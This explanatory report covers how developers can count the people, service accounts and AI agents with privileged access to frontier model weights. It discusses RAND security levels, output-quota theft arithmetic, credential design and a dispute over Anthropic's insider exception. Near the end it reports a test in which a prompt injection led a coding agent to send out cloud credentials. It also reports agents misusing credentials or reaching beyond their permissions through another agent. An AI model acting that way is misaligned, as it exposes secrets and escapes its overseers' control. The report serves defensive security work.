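# Measuring Who Has Privileged Access to Frontier AI Model Weights

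## What are model weights, and what is access to them?

Model weights are the learned numbers that determine what an AI model does. A developer stores them in very large files, and anyone who copies the files can run the model without the developer's safeguards. Theft therefore matters most for frontier models, which match or exceed the most capable systems of their time. Privileged access is the ability to read, copy or alter the weights, or to change who may do so. Counting the people, programs and machines with this access can give company leaders, auditors and regulators an early sign that a model is becoming easier to steal. The count depends on definitions, which in turn depend on what the files are and where they go.

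### What the files contain

A language model turns text into lists of numbers, combines them with other numbers, called weights, through dozens of layers of multiplication and addition, and produces a score for every possible next word or word fragment. The weights start out as random values. During training, a program gives the model a passage, measures how far its prediction was from the real continuation, and adjusts each weight slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error. After enough rounds of this, the weights hold what the model has learned.

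Engineers also call the weights parameters. The file's size is the number of parameters multiplied by the space each one takes. For example, the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 as an open-weight model, which means anyone may download its weights. It has 2.8 trillion parameters in 1.56 terabytes, according to Willison (2026), in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*. That is about four and a half bits per parameter. At two bytes per parameter, another common format, the same model would fill 5.6 terabytes.

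Files this large are slow to steal over a network. A connection of 100 megabits per second would need about 35 hours to move Kimi K3, which gives anyone watching the outgoing traffic time to notice. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) explains that the company restricts the flow of data out of the systems that hold its weights partly for this reason. Size is much less of an obstacle to someone who can attach a disk. Most of the experiments in *Anatomy of a Data Pipeline in Deep Learning Training* (Andersen, Shah and colleagues, 2026) ran on a machine with a single 7.68-terabyte drive, which has room for four copies of Kimi K3.

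### What a thief escapes

When a developer keeps its weights private, customers' questions and the model's answers all pass through machines the developer controls, so the developer can check both. Anthropic, for example, runs separate classifier models that monitor inputs and outputs and block a narrow range of material related to biological weapons. A developer can also close an abusive customer's account, fix a weakness when someone finds one, or withdraw the model.

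The weights file contains none of that machinery, so a thief can run the weights on other hardware without the classifiers or the logs. The model's training to refuse certain requests is stored in the weights, but further training can remove it. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) reports that thousands of open-weight text models exist in versions tuned specifically to disable safeguards. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) explains that a developer who releases weights on purpose can no longer detect patterns of abuse or trace a particular misuse to its source. The same is true when weights are stolen, and *AI Security Priorities* (2026) warns that a thief could redistribute an unrestricted version at scale.

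A thief needs more than the file to use a stolen model. RAND (2024), an American research organisation that interviewed 32 experts, says the thief also needs computing power and knowledge of the model's architecture, the arrangement of layers into which the weights fit. It priced the computing power at under half a cent per thousand tokens (word fragments), against a reported $78 million to train GPT-4. A thief might be able to infer the architecture from the weights themselves. The hardware is harder to obtain than the price per token suggests. *Joint Effects of GPU Server Topology, Parallelism, and Congestion Control* (Yuan, Xi and Liu, 2026) simulates Kimi K3 divided among 32 chips, each holding about 49 gigabytes of weights. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* argues that such demands concentrate the misuse of the largest models among well-resourced actors. Those actors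 are also the most likely to succeed in stealing the weights, so the hardware requirement offers limited reassurance.

### From training to users

Suppose a made-up developer, Larkfield, trains a frontier model. During training, thousands of chips in a data centre each hold part of the weights in memory. The program that runs the training has its own service account, an identity used by a program rather than a person. Researchers start and adjust the run, and engineers log in to machines that malfunction.

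The training program saves its state at intervals because machines fail often, and a crash could otherwise waste weeks of work. As Andersen and colleagues explain, each saved state, or checkpoint, holds the weights and the optimiser state, which consists of the running averages the training method uses to calculate its next adjustments. A widely used method called Adam keeps two such averages for every parameter, so a checkpoint is several times larger than the weights alone. *Supercharging Olmo-core for Efficient and Scalable MoE Training* (2026) gives the figures for a model of 166.7 billion parameters. Each parameter takes four bytes for the weight and four for each average, so the whole checkpoint comes to 1,863 gibibytes, or about two terabytes. The weights alone, stored at two bytes each, would take up a sixth of that space.

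A late checkpoint is as sensitive as the finished model, because a thief could discard everything in it except the weights. Training can also produce many checkpoints. Andersen and colleagues saved a small model of about three billion parameters every 100 training steps, which created roughly a thousand checkpoints a day, totaling 18 to 23 terabytes.

At the end of the run, Larkfield copies the finished weights to a central store, which storage administrators maintain and a backup program copies. If the files are encrypted, control of the keys matters as much as control of the disks. RAND recommends gathering all copies onto a limited number of monitored systems. But the speaker in *Security*, a talk on the website of the research organisation FAR.AI, said that weights sometimes still sit on researchers' own hardware and laptops.

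The model is then tested and trained further. Many testers only put questions to a running copy of the model and don't need the file. Other work requires the weights. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a draft standard for protection against the most capable states, lists training, inference (running the model to produce answers), fine-tuning (further training for a particular purpose) and mechanistic interpretability (the study of a model's internal workings). The draft would confine the systems for these tasks to isolated "weight enclaves" and keep research experiments run by AI models outside them.

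Some kinds of training put copies of the weights on more machines, because the model has to attempt tasks while it learns. Yao and He (2026), in *FlashNext-RL*, trained a version of the open-weight model Qwen3.8-Flash-Next this way on software engineering problems. One machine did the training and sent updated weights to six running copies on three other machines. Each cycle took 22 minutes on average.

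Finally, a deployment program copies the approved weights to the machines that answer users. On-call engineers can log in to those machines, and a cloud company may own them. Sometimes a separate organisation runs the model on its own premises, so its staff and software also handle the weights. Larkfield now has weights in many places. Each machine that stores them or loads them into memory is a host, and each host has its own set of people and programs that can reach it.

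### How permissions work

Computer systems control access to weights files through identities, permissions and credentials. An identity is anything the system can recognise and grant permissions to, whether a person's account or a program's. A credential proves that identity, and can be a password, a physical security key or, for a program, a long secret string. The system checks the credential, not who is using it, so a thief with a working credential has the same access as its owner.

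Large organisations usually put identities into groups and bundle permissions into roles, rather than granting permissions one at a time. A "weight reader" role, for example, might allow its holder to list, open and copy the files in one store. An entitlement is one permission held by one identity, so when Larkfield attaches that role to a group of 12 people, it creates 36 entitlements, three for each person. Adding a thirteenth person creates three more, perhaps without anyone thinking about weights. Anthropic reports that it combines roles with "least privilege", the principle that an identity should hold only the permissions its work requires.

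An administrator is an identity that can change these arrangements. An administrator who can't open the weights may still be able to join a group that can, so the definition of privileged access includes the power to change who has access. Two-party control limits that power by requiring a second person to approve each access or change before it takes effect. At Anthropic, an employee who needs the weights must present a physical security key, give a reason and get a second party's authorisation. The permission expires after a limited time.

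### Using a model and reaching its weights

A person can use a model by typing into a chat window, and a company can use one through software that sends requests to an application programming interface (API), the channel by which one program calls on another. Both send text and receive text back, but neither receives the weights. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) treats model access as a spectrum that runs from internal use only, through hosted and API access, to full public release. An employee who can copy a closed model's weights is, for practical purposes, at the public-release end of that spectrum, with the same access that everyone has to an open model.

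An incident in April 2026 shows how using a model differs from having its weights. Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026) reported that members of a private online forum began using Claude Mythos, which Anthropic had offered only to selected companies, on the day the company announced it. Fortune (2026) reported that one member worked for an Anthropic contractor and that the group guessed where the model was located. Anthropic said it had found no evidence of any effect on its core systems, according to The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic’s restricted Mythos AI model*. This was a serious failure to control who used a powerful model, but Anthropic and its partners can cut off use that depends on their machines, which they could not do if someone had copied the weights and was running them elsewhere.

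The boundary between use and access is unclear in some cases. Some API customers can fine-tune a model. They usually supply examples, and the developer's machines produce a copy with adjusted weights that the customers can query but not download, so this counts as use. Distillation, in which a rival asks a model many questions and trains an imitation on the answers, is harder to classify. RAND lists it among 38 ways of attacking model weights, but it requires no privileged access, so a count of privileged access would not include it.

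### Why count access

A key risk indicator is a number that an organisation tracks over time to detect when a risk is growing. For instance, a bank may track the share of borrowers who are late with a payment, since late payments tend to rise before defaults do.

The number of thefts is a nearly useless measure of how well developers protect their model weights, because a careless developer and a careful one both report zero until one of them has its weights stolen. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) found no confirmed, publicly documented theft of model weights as of December 2025. RAND, which looked at leaks, knew of one irreversible leak, or arguably two, among the leading models of their time.

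The people and accounts with access to model weights can be counted before anything goes wrong. Each person could take the weights or be pressured by someone who wants them, and each account has a credential that could be stolen. RAND calls reducing the number of people with authorised access a critical part of defending against insiders, although its experts disagreed about how far to go. More access does mean more risk, but there are too few known cases to say how much risk each additional person adds.

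An indicator also has to mean the same thing every time someone reads it, but "how many have access?" can be interpreted in several ways. For example, four identities might have different kinds of access to the same folder of weights. Asha can read the folder until someone removes her permission. Ben can request permission for four hours at a time, and did so once this week, on Monday morning. Carla cannot open the files but administers the group that can. A backup program has permanent permission to read the folder and copies it every night.

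| Who counts | Tuesday at noon | Monday to Friday |
|---|---|---|
| People able to read the weights | 1 | 2 |
| People with privileged access | 2 | 3 |
| People and programs with privileged access | 3 | 4 |

Every number from one to four is correct under some version of the question, and other definitions would change the figures again. Anthropic's safety policy puts people who may ask for temporary access to "systems that process model weights" in the same group as those whose access is permanent. Under that wording, Ben also counts on Tuesday, although he can't read anything at noon. An engineer who maintains the machines that answer users might count too, even if they have never had permission to open the folder. A usable count has to specify the kind of access, the kind of holder, and the period it covers.

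Larkfield's official access list has 40 people on it. The list omits service accounts, and because it comes from the company's records on a single day, it may also miss people who can reach the weights but aren't in those records. It also doesn't distinguish an engineer who can copy the whole model from a manager who can only approve another person's request.

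## Which people should be counted?

The 40 people on Larkfield's list can do very different things with the weights. Some could leave with the whole model on a disk. Others could get only a fragment, even after years of trying. A few can't open the files at all but help decide who can. A useful count sorts these people by what each could take. It also needs a rule for people who work close to the weights but have no obvious place on the list, such as an outside tester or a technician at a cloud company.

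### Grades of access

RAND's 2024 report offers a way to sort people by their access to model weights. It describes five security levels, each designed to stop a stronger class of attacker than the last. The third should stop criminal hacking groups and disloyal employees. At that level, people may work with the weights only through "permitted interfaces", which make the weights hard to steal. Even authorised staff may not open the files directly, because anyone who can open a file can copy it. The interfaces and RAND's copying rules together give five grades of access.

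The people with the most access can copy the weights. Every developer needs some people who can do this, to set up a new data centre or duplicate a model for users. RAND proposes that several people approve each copy, including a senior executive such as the chief information security officer, and that the company agree the number of copies in advance and record each one.

The next group is people who can read the weights directly. RAND would allow this only on an isolated network, in a room where nobody can bring in or take out an electronic device. Engineers inside can run any code and see as much output as they like. The arrangement relies on people being unable to memorize or write down much. RAND considered it promising for the most flexible research, though expensive and difficult to extend to many people. On an ordinary server, anyone with read access could take a copy of the whole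 model, whatever their job.

A researcher with less access can run any code on the weights but gets back only a limited amount of output. In RAND's example, the researcher sends code and data to a server through one channel and gets results through another, which carries at most 400 kilobytes an hour. That is about the length of a short novel, enough for many experimental results but only a tiny part of a frontier model.

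Narrow interfaces allow only operations that the security team has checked in advance. RAND suggests two such operations for fine-tuning. One takes text that software has converted into lists of numbers, runs it through the model and returns the output of the last layer. The other takes gradients, which are numbers showing how that output should change to reduce the error, and works backwards through the model to calculate the matching gradients for the input. The researcher can use both without seeing the weights.

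Such an interface is easy to get wrong. If a function returns one weight at a time, a program could call it repeatedly until it had them all. RAND also warns against letting engineers run the model with an error formula of their choice and see the result, because they could choose a formula that equals one of the weights, then do the same for each of the others.

Finally, people who only query the model should not be counted, because they have no privileged access.

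A company that sorts its staff this way may find more people near the highest level of access than it expected. RAND noted that many workflows, including popular software for debugging and interpretability research, give users the full weights and so don't use any of the interfaces it would permit. Researchers who rely on these tools may be able to copy the model, even if they have never thought of doing so.

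RAND's higher security levels have tighter interfaces. At the fourth level, hardware limits the output of every continuous connection between the protected area and the outside world, and the connections accept only simple requests for inference or, where necessary, training. Later work, such as the draft SL5 Standard for AI Security, which uses weight enclaves, goes further towards isolation. This changes where people work with the weights, but the grades still apply, because one person inside an enclave might be able to open the files while another can only start a training run.

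### Why one headcount misleads

Each of Larkfield's 40 people appears once in the breakdown, at the highest grade they hold, so that an engineer with three permissions isn't counted three times.

| What they can do | People | What one of them could take alone |
|---|---|---|
| Make official copies | 4 | The whole model |
| Read the files directly | 8 | The whole model |
| Run any code, with limited output | 10 | A small part each month |
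| Train through a narrow interface | 9 | Very little, if the interface works as designed |
| Approve requests or administer accounts | 9 | Nothing directly |
| Only query the model | Not on the list | The model's answers |

The first two rows cover the 12 people who hold the "weight reader" role. Any one of them could take all the weights. The other 28 would need a software flaw, a lot of time or someone else's help to do so.

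The total headcount doesn't show how many people could take the whole model alone. If Larkfield moved six of its eight direct readers to the limited-output server, that number would fall from 12 to 6, but the headcount would still be 40. If instead five users of the narrow interface left the company and three new engineers received the reader role, the headcount would fall to 38 while the number who could take the whole model rose to 15. A board that saw only the headcount would wrongly conclude that the weights had become safer.

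Sorting by grade also makes it easier to decide who should have access. Authorising fewer people makes someone's work harder, but RAND argued that more restrictive interfaces can ease much of this conflict between security and productivity. A researcher who moves to the limited-output server can keep running experiments but can no longer take a copy of the model.

### What an output quota lets through

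People with limited output are the hardest to weigh against the rest, because each of them can take part of the weights. RAND suggests giving each approved researcher a quota of one gigabyte of output a month and capping the number of accounts with a quota, for example at 50. If all 50 accounts used their whole quota to smuggle out weights, they would take 50 gigabytes a month and need 20 months to take all the weights of a one-terabyte model. One account alone would need about 83 years.

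A thief doesn't need the full file, though. Models still perform decently with only four bits per weight, so a model stored at two bytes per weight can be shrunk to a quarter of its size. Many frontier models also consist of "experts", groups of weights of which only some are active at a time, and RAND says that stealing perhaps 25% of such a model might be enough to provide dangerous capabilities. Together, these two shortcuts could reduce what a thief needs to copy to a sixteenth of the original file size. The saving is smaller for a model like Kimi K3, which already uses about four and a half bits per weight, but thieves may find other shortcuts.

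RAND therefore advises companies to assume that the effective size of the weights is at least ten times smaller than the actual size, and preferably smaller still. The time a theft takes is the effective size divided by the monthly output of all the accounts the thief controls:

| Accounts the thief controls | Months to remove 1,000 GB | Months to remove 100 GB |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 100 |
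| 9 | 111 | 11 |
| 50 | 20 | 2 |

At the smaller size, 50 accounts could each month remove half of what the thief needs. Nine accounts could finish within a year. A lone researcher would need more than eight years, by which time the model would probably be of little interest. The quota therefore works well against one disloyal employee but badly against an outsider who has stolen dozens of credentials.

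RAND's figures are also hard to reconcile with each other. RAND suggests keeping total output below about 1% of the size of the weights per year, but if the 50 researchers all used their full quotas, they would output 600 gigabytes a year, or 60% of a one-terabyte model. Staying within 1% would limit each researcher to about 17 megabytes a month, or less than two with the tenfold discount. Perhaps RAND expected most people to use little of their quota.

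If each user has a separate output quota, every new account adds to what a group of thieves could take. A limit on the whole server avoids this problem. At 400 kilobytes an hour, RAND's example server can release about 3.5 gigabytes a year whether it has five users or 500, though each new user is another possible thief. So the number of people with limited output means little unless the company also states the limit and says whether people share it.

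### Approvers, administrators and executives

An approver can't open the weights, but someone else may need the approver's consent to open them. Six of the nine people in the fifth row of Larkfield's table are approvers. A thief could bribe or deceive one of them. RAND points out that people who help an adversary often believe they are doing something legitimate. Approvers should be counted, but separately, because an approver can't get access to the weights without a second person.

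That stops being true if someone can approve their own request, or if a thief controls two people's accounts. RAND's fourth level guards against the second danger by requiring at least 24 hours between proposing a change to the software that controls access to the weights and approving it. An attacker with several employees' devices therefore can't do both overnight.

The other three people in that row administer accounts. They count too, even if none of them has ever used administrator powers to reach the weights and doing so would take several steps.

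Some security staff should be counted and others shouldn't. An analyst who reads the access logs can see who opened the weights and when, but can't open them. An engineer who maintains the limited-output server might never run an experiment, but could raise the limit by changing one number. The engineer counts under RAND's second level, which treats as sensitive any direct access to the weights, any code that can reach them, and any code or settings that affect the system's security. If a second person has to approve each change, the engineer can't act alone, and the company should record that next to the figure. Security staff who review other people's requests before they go ahead, as RAND recommends at its third level, are also approvers.

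Executives are harder to count because their power over staff doesn't depend on computer permissions. A count of permissions should leave out a chief executive who has no permission to reach the weights, but include a chief information security officer who must approve each copy, as an approver. Either of them could still put pressure on a subordinate, and RAND's list of attacks includes cases where an organisation's own leaders agree to give outsiders access. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) addresses a related danger for the time when AI can automate most research or greatly accelerate it. It recommends controls strong enough to restrict employees and contractors, "up to and including the company’s CEO", from getting around the rules on how staff may use the models. A headcount can't measure executives' power over staff, and adding every senior manager would make the list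 longer without showing who can reach the weights.

### Contractors and outside testers

A contractor with the reader role can take as much as an employee with the same role. RAND cites the theft of millions of personnel records from the US Office of Personnel Management by attackers who got in with a credential they stole from a subcontractor. Leaving contractors off the list because they work for another company would hide this kind of exposure.

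Many contractors, however, have no access to the weights. AI developers pay large numbers of people to talk to their models and rate the answers. ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) summarises a case in which about 50,000 such workers, vetted only by the companies that employed them, used Anthropic's models for almost a year without the filters that block help with biological weapons. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) calls this the most serious matter in Anthropic's report.

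In a separate incident in April 2026, contractors exploited a flaw in a data-collection platform to get an API key, a credential for sending requests to a model. The key worked for several models, including Claude Mythos Preview, which they could access for about two weeks. According to ai.rud.is, Anthropic contained the problem within 90 minutes of learning about it, and nobody had accessed the weights.

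A company should track cases like these separately from its count of people with access to the weights. If Larkfield had 50,000 raters and included them, its count would be 50,040, and an increase from 12 to 24 in the number of people who can take the whole model would raise the count by about 0.02%.

Outside testers should be counted the same way. Most only send questions to a running model, but some need much more access. At its third level, RAND recommends that the company hire an elite team to attack its systems and give that team employee credentials, the system's design and code, and any other access it requests. These testers count at whatever grade their credentials allow until the company withdraws those credentials, even though their job is to improve security.

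Cloud-company employees are harder to classify than any of these groups. The developer may never have given them permission to open the weights, but they run the buildings and machines where the weights are stored. How much they could extract depends on the hardware and encryption. RAND's third security level requires that no third-party service have access to the weights, which raises the question of whether being able to touch the machine counts as access. People argued publicly about this question in Anthropic's case in November 2025.

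### The dispute over "sophisticated insiders"

Anthropic applies AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) safeguards to its more capable models. The policy in force at the time said that these safeguards should protect the weights against most attackers, including "corporate espionage teams". It made an exception for "sophisticated insiders", meaning those who had, or could request, access to systems that process model weights. Anthropic did promise controls against "basic insiders", who had no such access. Until May 2025, the policy had excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for a state.

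Oliver Habryka (2025), who runs the online forum LessWrong, argued in *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments* that the company was breaking this policy. He noted that Amazon, Google and Microsoft all offered Claude from their own data centres, so the weights were on machines in many of them. If a senior executive at one of these companies ordered it, a corporate espionage team could get virtually unlimited physical access to those machines and, he thought, extract the weights without much difficulty. He considered this unlikely, and put the chance that any of the three would think an attempt worth the risk within a year at about 6%. But the policy listed corporate espionage teams among the attackers it covered, and he read "insiders" as people who worked for Anthropic, or at most its contractors.

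Jason Clinton, Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer, replied that the company extended ASL-3 protections to everywhere it deployed its models, including clouds, and had made no exceptions. He said he couldn't discuss particular partnerships. Habryka then asked whether this meant that no cloud provider could extract the weights, even with an executive's support. According to Habryka, Clinton answered briefly that the May 2025 change addressed the concern.

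Holden Karnofsky, who also works at Anthropic, made the argument about the May 2025 change more fully. He wrote that the attack Habryka described was outside the policy's scope because the people involved would be sophisticated insiders. He thought it natural to group everyone with authorised access, whoever employed them. Such people are hard to defend against for similar reasons, and a company already has its own motives to keep the group small and vet its members.

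Habryka objected that Karnofsky's definition made the group enormous. He estimated that it covered some 2,000 to 3,000 people, whereas he and the others he had asked had expected 50 to 100. Both figures are informal guesses, and Anthropic has not published a number. Karnofsky doubted the larger figure. He didn't think thousands of people at Anthropic's partners had authorised access to the weights, and he expected most of the people who met the definition to be inside the company.

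Karnofsky and Habryka were using the word "access" differently. Karnofsky meant access to the weights that someone had authorised. Habryka meant access to the systems that process the weights, which was the policy's wording. A data-centre manager might be able to walk up to a machine, and perhaps log in to it, without Anthropic's authorisation to open the weights. Karnofsky conceded that he had been thinking of authorised access, and said that even after asking around he wasn't sure why the policy used the other wording.

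The concession narrowed the definition but brought back Habryka's original complaint. If cloud employees without authorised access are not sophisticated insiders, the exception doesn't apply to them, and Anthropic has promised to protect the weights against them. Karnofsky accepted that they were in scope, and his impression was that Anthropic was highly protected against them, though he added that the judgement wasn't his to make. He also pointed out that a person may have authorised access to weights and still be unable to take them anywhere else, which matters for any count. A researcher on RAND's limited-output server is in roughly that position.

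Habryka was right about the wording. "Systems that process model weights" includes a machine that a technician can log in to but isn't permitted to copy from, and most readers would not expect "insider" to include another company's staff. RAND's usage supports Karnofsky only a little, because RAND gives company employees as an example of insider threats, which leaves room for others, but discusses only employees nearly everywhere else. The exchange didn't resolve the separate question of whether a cloud company's staff could extract the weights.

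The size of the excluded group also affects protection against outsiders. Another participant in the discussion observed that criminals typically break in by hacking an insider and using that person's access. If the exception covers a large share of the technical staff, a promise to stop organised criminals is harder to keep, because there are more accounts they could use to get in.

### What Anthropic's later documents changed

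Habryka had proposed that Anthropic openly exempt the major cloud providers, replace the word "insider", or at least define it. Karnofsky said he would push for the next version of the policy to clarify or revise the point.

Three months later, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026) kept both the exception and the disputed phrase. One appendix excludes "sophisticated insiders, or insiders who have persistent access to systems that process model weights". A footnote in a later appendix on weight security defines sophisticated insiders more broadly, adding people who can request time-limited access. Someone like Ben, who can request four hours at a time, fits the footnote's definition but not the description of persistent access. Neither passage says whether a cloud company's employees can be insiders.

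The July 2026 version of Anthropic's policy no longer defines the term. According to its history of past changes, Anthropic made the May 2025 exception because "the relatively small number of employees who might be capable of model theft" did not significantly affect the level of risk. The words "employees" and "relatively small" fit the group of 50 to 100 that Habryka had expected better than one of 2,000 to 3,000. But the policy also refers to "malicious employees and other insiders", so some insiders are evidently not employees. The risk report that followed in August still placed sophisticated insiders outside the scope of the protections, according to ai.rud.is.

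A developer can avoid this confusion by publishing two numbers: how many people it has authorised to reach the weights, by grade, and how many can log in to or physically handle the machines that process them. Each number should separate the developer's staff from contractors and cloud-company employees. The developer may have to ask its cloud provider for the number of cloud-company employees. If the provider won't say, the developer should report the figure as unknown, since leaving it out would make it look like zero.

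## How should software accounts and AI agents be counted?

Larkfield's list of 40 people leaves out the programs that use the weights, although programs open the files far more often than people do. When one of Larkfield's machines restarts overnight, its program has to reload the model with nobody there to type a password. The program therefore needs its own service account, with permissions that work unattended.

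Training jobs, inference servers, backup tools and the software-release systems that distribute approved weights all need a software account. An evaluation pipeline, which runs automatic tests on each new version of the model, may need one too.

These programs don't all need the same permissions. The inference server doesn't need to alter the weights, and a backup tool can copy encrypted files without being able to decrypt them. An evaluation pipeline that only sends questions to a running copy of the model needs no access to the weight files, so a count of privileged access should exclude it, just as it excludes testers who only query the model.

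### How a program proves its identity

The older method uses a long-lived key, a long secret string that the system generates when an engineer creates the service account. The engineer saves the string where the program can read it, often in a settings file, and the program sends the string, or a signature calculated from it, with every request. The weights store checks that the key belongs to the account and that the account has permission, then sends the files. The key works until someone cancels it, so anyone who finds a copy, perhaps in an old backup or a message to a colleague, can do everything the program can do, possibly for years.

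Newer systems issue a short-lived credential to a job while it runs:

1. The scheduler, which assigns work to machines, starts the job and records where it is running.
2. The machine gives the job a digitally signed document that identifies both of them.
3. The job sends the document to a credential service, which checks the signature and looks up whether this job may use the account.
4. The service issues a token, a temporary credential that expires after, say, an hour.
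5. The job presents the token to the weights store, which checks the signature, the expiry time and the account's permissions before it sends anything.
6. Shortly before the token expires, the job requests another.

A thief who steals a short-lived token has to download the weights before it expires. In an hour, the thief could download 45 gigabytes at 100 megabits per second, about 3% of Kimi K3. At 10 gigabits per second, the whole model would take 21 minutes, so short-lived tokens protect the weights much better if the developer also limits outgoing data.

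Short-lived tokens do little against someone who controls the machine, because that person can keep requesting new ones. Anyone who can start a job under the account or edit the rule that the credential service looks up can do the same. When a developer replaces a long-lived key with short-lived tokens, it has to find out who can launch the job instead of who has a copy of the key.

Anthropic described a version of these controls in an April 2026 risk update on Claude Mythos Preview. Privileged cloud identities must reauthenticate every hour, and its systems reject operations on sensitive resources that come from outside approved network locations, even if the credential is valid. Anthropic doesn't say whether the hourly rule covers programs as well as people.

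### One account, 5,000 machines, 15 engineers

Suppose Larkfield serves users from 5,000 machines. Each runs a copy of the same inference program, and all the copies use one service account that can read the weights. Fifteen engineers can act as that account or change the code that runs under it.

| Counting rule | Result | What the number measures |
|---|---|---|
| By account | 1 | Sets of permissions that someone granted and could withdraw |
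| By running instance | 5,000 | Places where a thief could find a working credential |
| By people in control | 15 | People who could misuse the account or let someone else do so |

The number of accounts is the easiest measure to collect, because the permission system already lists them. It's also easy to reduce without making anything safer. If Larkfield moved its backup tool and evaluation pipeline onto the inference account, three accounts would become one, but a flaw in any of the three programs would then expose the permissions of all of them.

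Counting instances shows how widely a credential has spread. If a thief had a one-in-100,000 chance of breaking into any given machine in a year, and the chances were independent, the chance of getting into at least one of the 5,000 would be 1 − (1 − 0.00001)^5,000, or about 5%. In practice the chances aren't independent, since one flaw in the shared program could expose every machine. If all the machines store the same long-lived key, one theft compromises the account everywhere, and cancelling the key interrupts service on all 5,000. If each machine has its own token, Larkfield can cut off one and leave the rest running.

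But the number of instances is too noisy to use as a headline figure. Larkfield might shut down 2,000 machines on a quiet night and restart them in the morning without anyone making a decision about access.

The count of 15 engineers belongs beside the headcount because both count people, but adding the two could count someone twice, since an engineer may already be on the list of 40. Twelve people on that list can take the whole model alone. If nobody else has to approve the engineers' changes, the total number of people who can do so is between 15 (if all 12 are also among the engineers) and 27 (if none are). Larkfield has to compare names to find the exact number. It also has to decide how far back to trace control, because someone who can't edit the inference program may be able to edit a component the program relies on.

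The counting rule also changes the ratio of software identities to people. Suppose Larkfield has 20 service accounts that can reach the weights. Its 40 listed people outnumber the software two to one if accounts are counted, but the inference program alone outnumbers the people 125 to one if instances are counted. Companies that sell identity-management software have a commercial reason to prefer the larger ratio, so their figures mean little unless they explain what they counted.

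The same goes for a developer's claim to have reduced its count. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that a company-wide security effort begun in April reduced "human and automated accounts with standing access" to systems that contain weights or customer data. Standing access is permission that stays in force until someone removes it. Including automated accounts is an improvement on a list like Larkfield's. But Anthropic gave no figures, and it could have lowered the number by deleting unneeded accounts or by merging accounts.

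### What to record about each account

Four further measures help to show whether the accounts behind the total are in good order. Larkfield's 20 accounts hold 60 permissions between them.

| Measure | Larkfield's figure |
|---|---|
| Accounts with no named owner | 3 of 20 |
| Accounts with a credential more than 90 days old | 4 of 20 (the oldest is 26 months) |
| Accounts that more than one program uses | 5 of 20 |
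| Permissions that no program has used for 90 days | 18 of 60 |

Software accounts usually lose their owners when engineers change jobs. The accounts keep working, and colleagues hesitate to delete them because they don't know what would break. Each account's owner should be a current employee rather than a team's shared mailbox, which can remain in use after everyone who understood the account has left.

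The age of the oldest credential is more informative than the median age. Sixteen of Larkfield's accounts use one-hour tokens, so the median is under an hour, even though one key has been valid for more than two years. Replacing that key would lower the maximum age, but would make the weights safer only if Larkfield also cancelled the old key.

When different programs share an account, each gets the permissions that the others need, and the logs record the account that opened a file but may not record the program. The inference account isn't shared in this sense, because all 5,000 copies do the same work.

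Removing unused permissions limits what a thief can do with a stolen credential. Thieves who stole an API key from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, could use it only on public models because it had no permission for anything more sensitive, according to the security vendor GajShield's *Attackers steal METR API key and consume AI credits worth about 600000*. But some unused permissions are necessary. The permission to restore weights from a backup might go unused for years and then be essential, so someone should review each of the 18 before deleting it.

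### Whose permissions does an agent use?

An AI agent is a model that carries out a task using software tools, such as a command line, without a person directing each step. An ordinary service account runs code written in advance, whereas an agent's next action depends on what it reads along the way. Its assigned task therefore does not reliably predict what it might do with its permissions.

Anthropic's Clinton (2026), in *Zero risk isn't the job*, describes three ways AI agents get access to systems. Some use a service account for a single job, with no person's identity attached. Others use an employee's credentials while the employee is at the keyboard and responsible for the result. Between these are agents that act under a person's delegated identity in systems that person isn't watching, and Clinton warns that accountability becomes ambiguous in this case.

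An agent with its own service account is simple to count, although the company should label it as an agent. Access is harder to see when an agent inherits a person's permissions. For example, if Asha has standing permission to read the weights and starts an agent under her own account, the access list will still show only Asha, but anyone who can influence what the agent reads might reach the weights through it.

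Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* describes a February 2026 test at the company in which a researcher sent an employee a prompt that looked like a routine request for help. The employee ran it in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. The prompt's set-up steps included an instruction to read a file of cloud credentials and send its contents to an outside address, and Claude did so in 24 of 25 repeats. Anthropic commented that a human contractor with the same script would have done the same thing. That is a fair defence of the model, but it is also a good reason to count it as a holder of access.

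An agent can also misuse credentials without an attacker. Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report says that Claude Opus 4.6 very rarely used credentials in ways the user had not intended.

Larkfield could therefore report how many of its 12 readers run agents that inherit their permissions. It would be better to give those agents narrower permissions than the readers have. In Claude Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office work, the user's credentials stay outside the virtual machine where the agent's code runs. The machine receives a token with reduced permissions for that session, and Anthropic can revoke the token without changing the user's access. If Asha's agent had a token that let it plan experiments but not open the weights, it would no longer belong in the count.

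An agent should count as having access if it can use credentials to obtain the weights, even if it never sees those credentials. Clinton describes a proxy that adds the real credentials to an agent's requests after they leave its isolated environment. This stops the agent from leaking the credentials, but the agent still has access to the weights if it can fetch them through the proxy.

There is no settled convention for counting software accounts and AI agents. Anthropic asks whether an agent should have its own identity or inherit its user's permissions, and suggests that the answer may be a blend. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), a draft for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, also covers agent identity and permissions. The institute's cybersecurity centre, the NCCoE, has since released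 a summary of the comments it received and is inviting more, according to its *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*.

Even an accurate list of an agent's permissions can understate what the agent can do. Clinton's team built an agent to help with security incidents. It could read logs, post messages and draft documents, but had no access to code. In November 2025 the team replaced the agent's model, Claude Opus 4, with Opus 4.5 and changed nothing else. During an incident, the agent found the cause of the fault and, before any human had arrived, asked a second agent that could write code to prepare a fix. A person reviewed the fix before it went live. No harm resulted, but a company that had checked the first agent's permissions would not have expected it to produce a code change.

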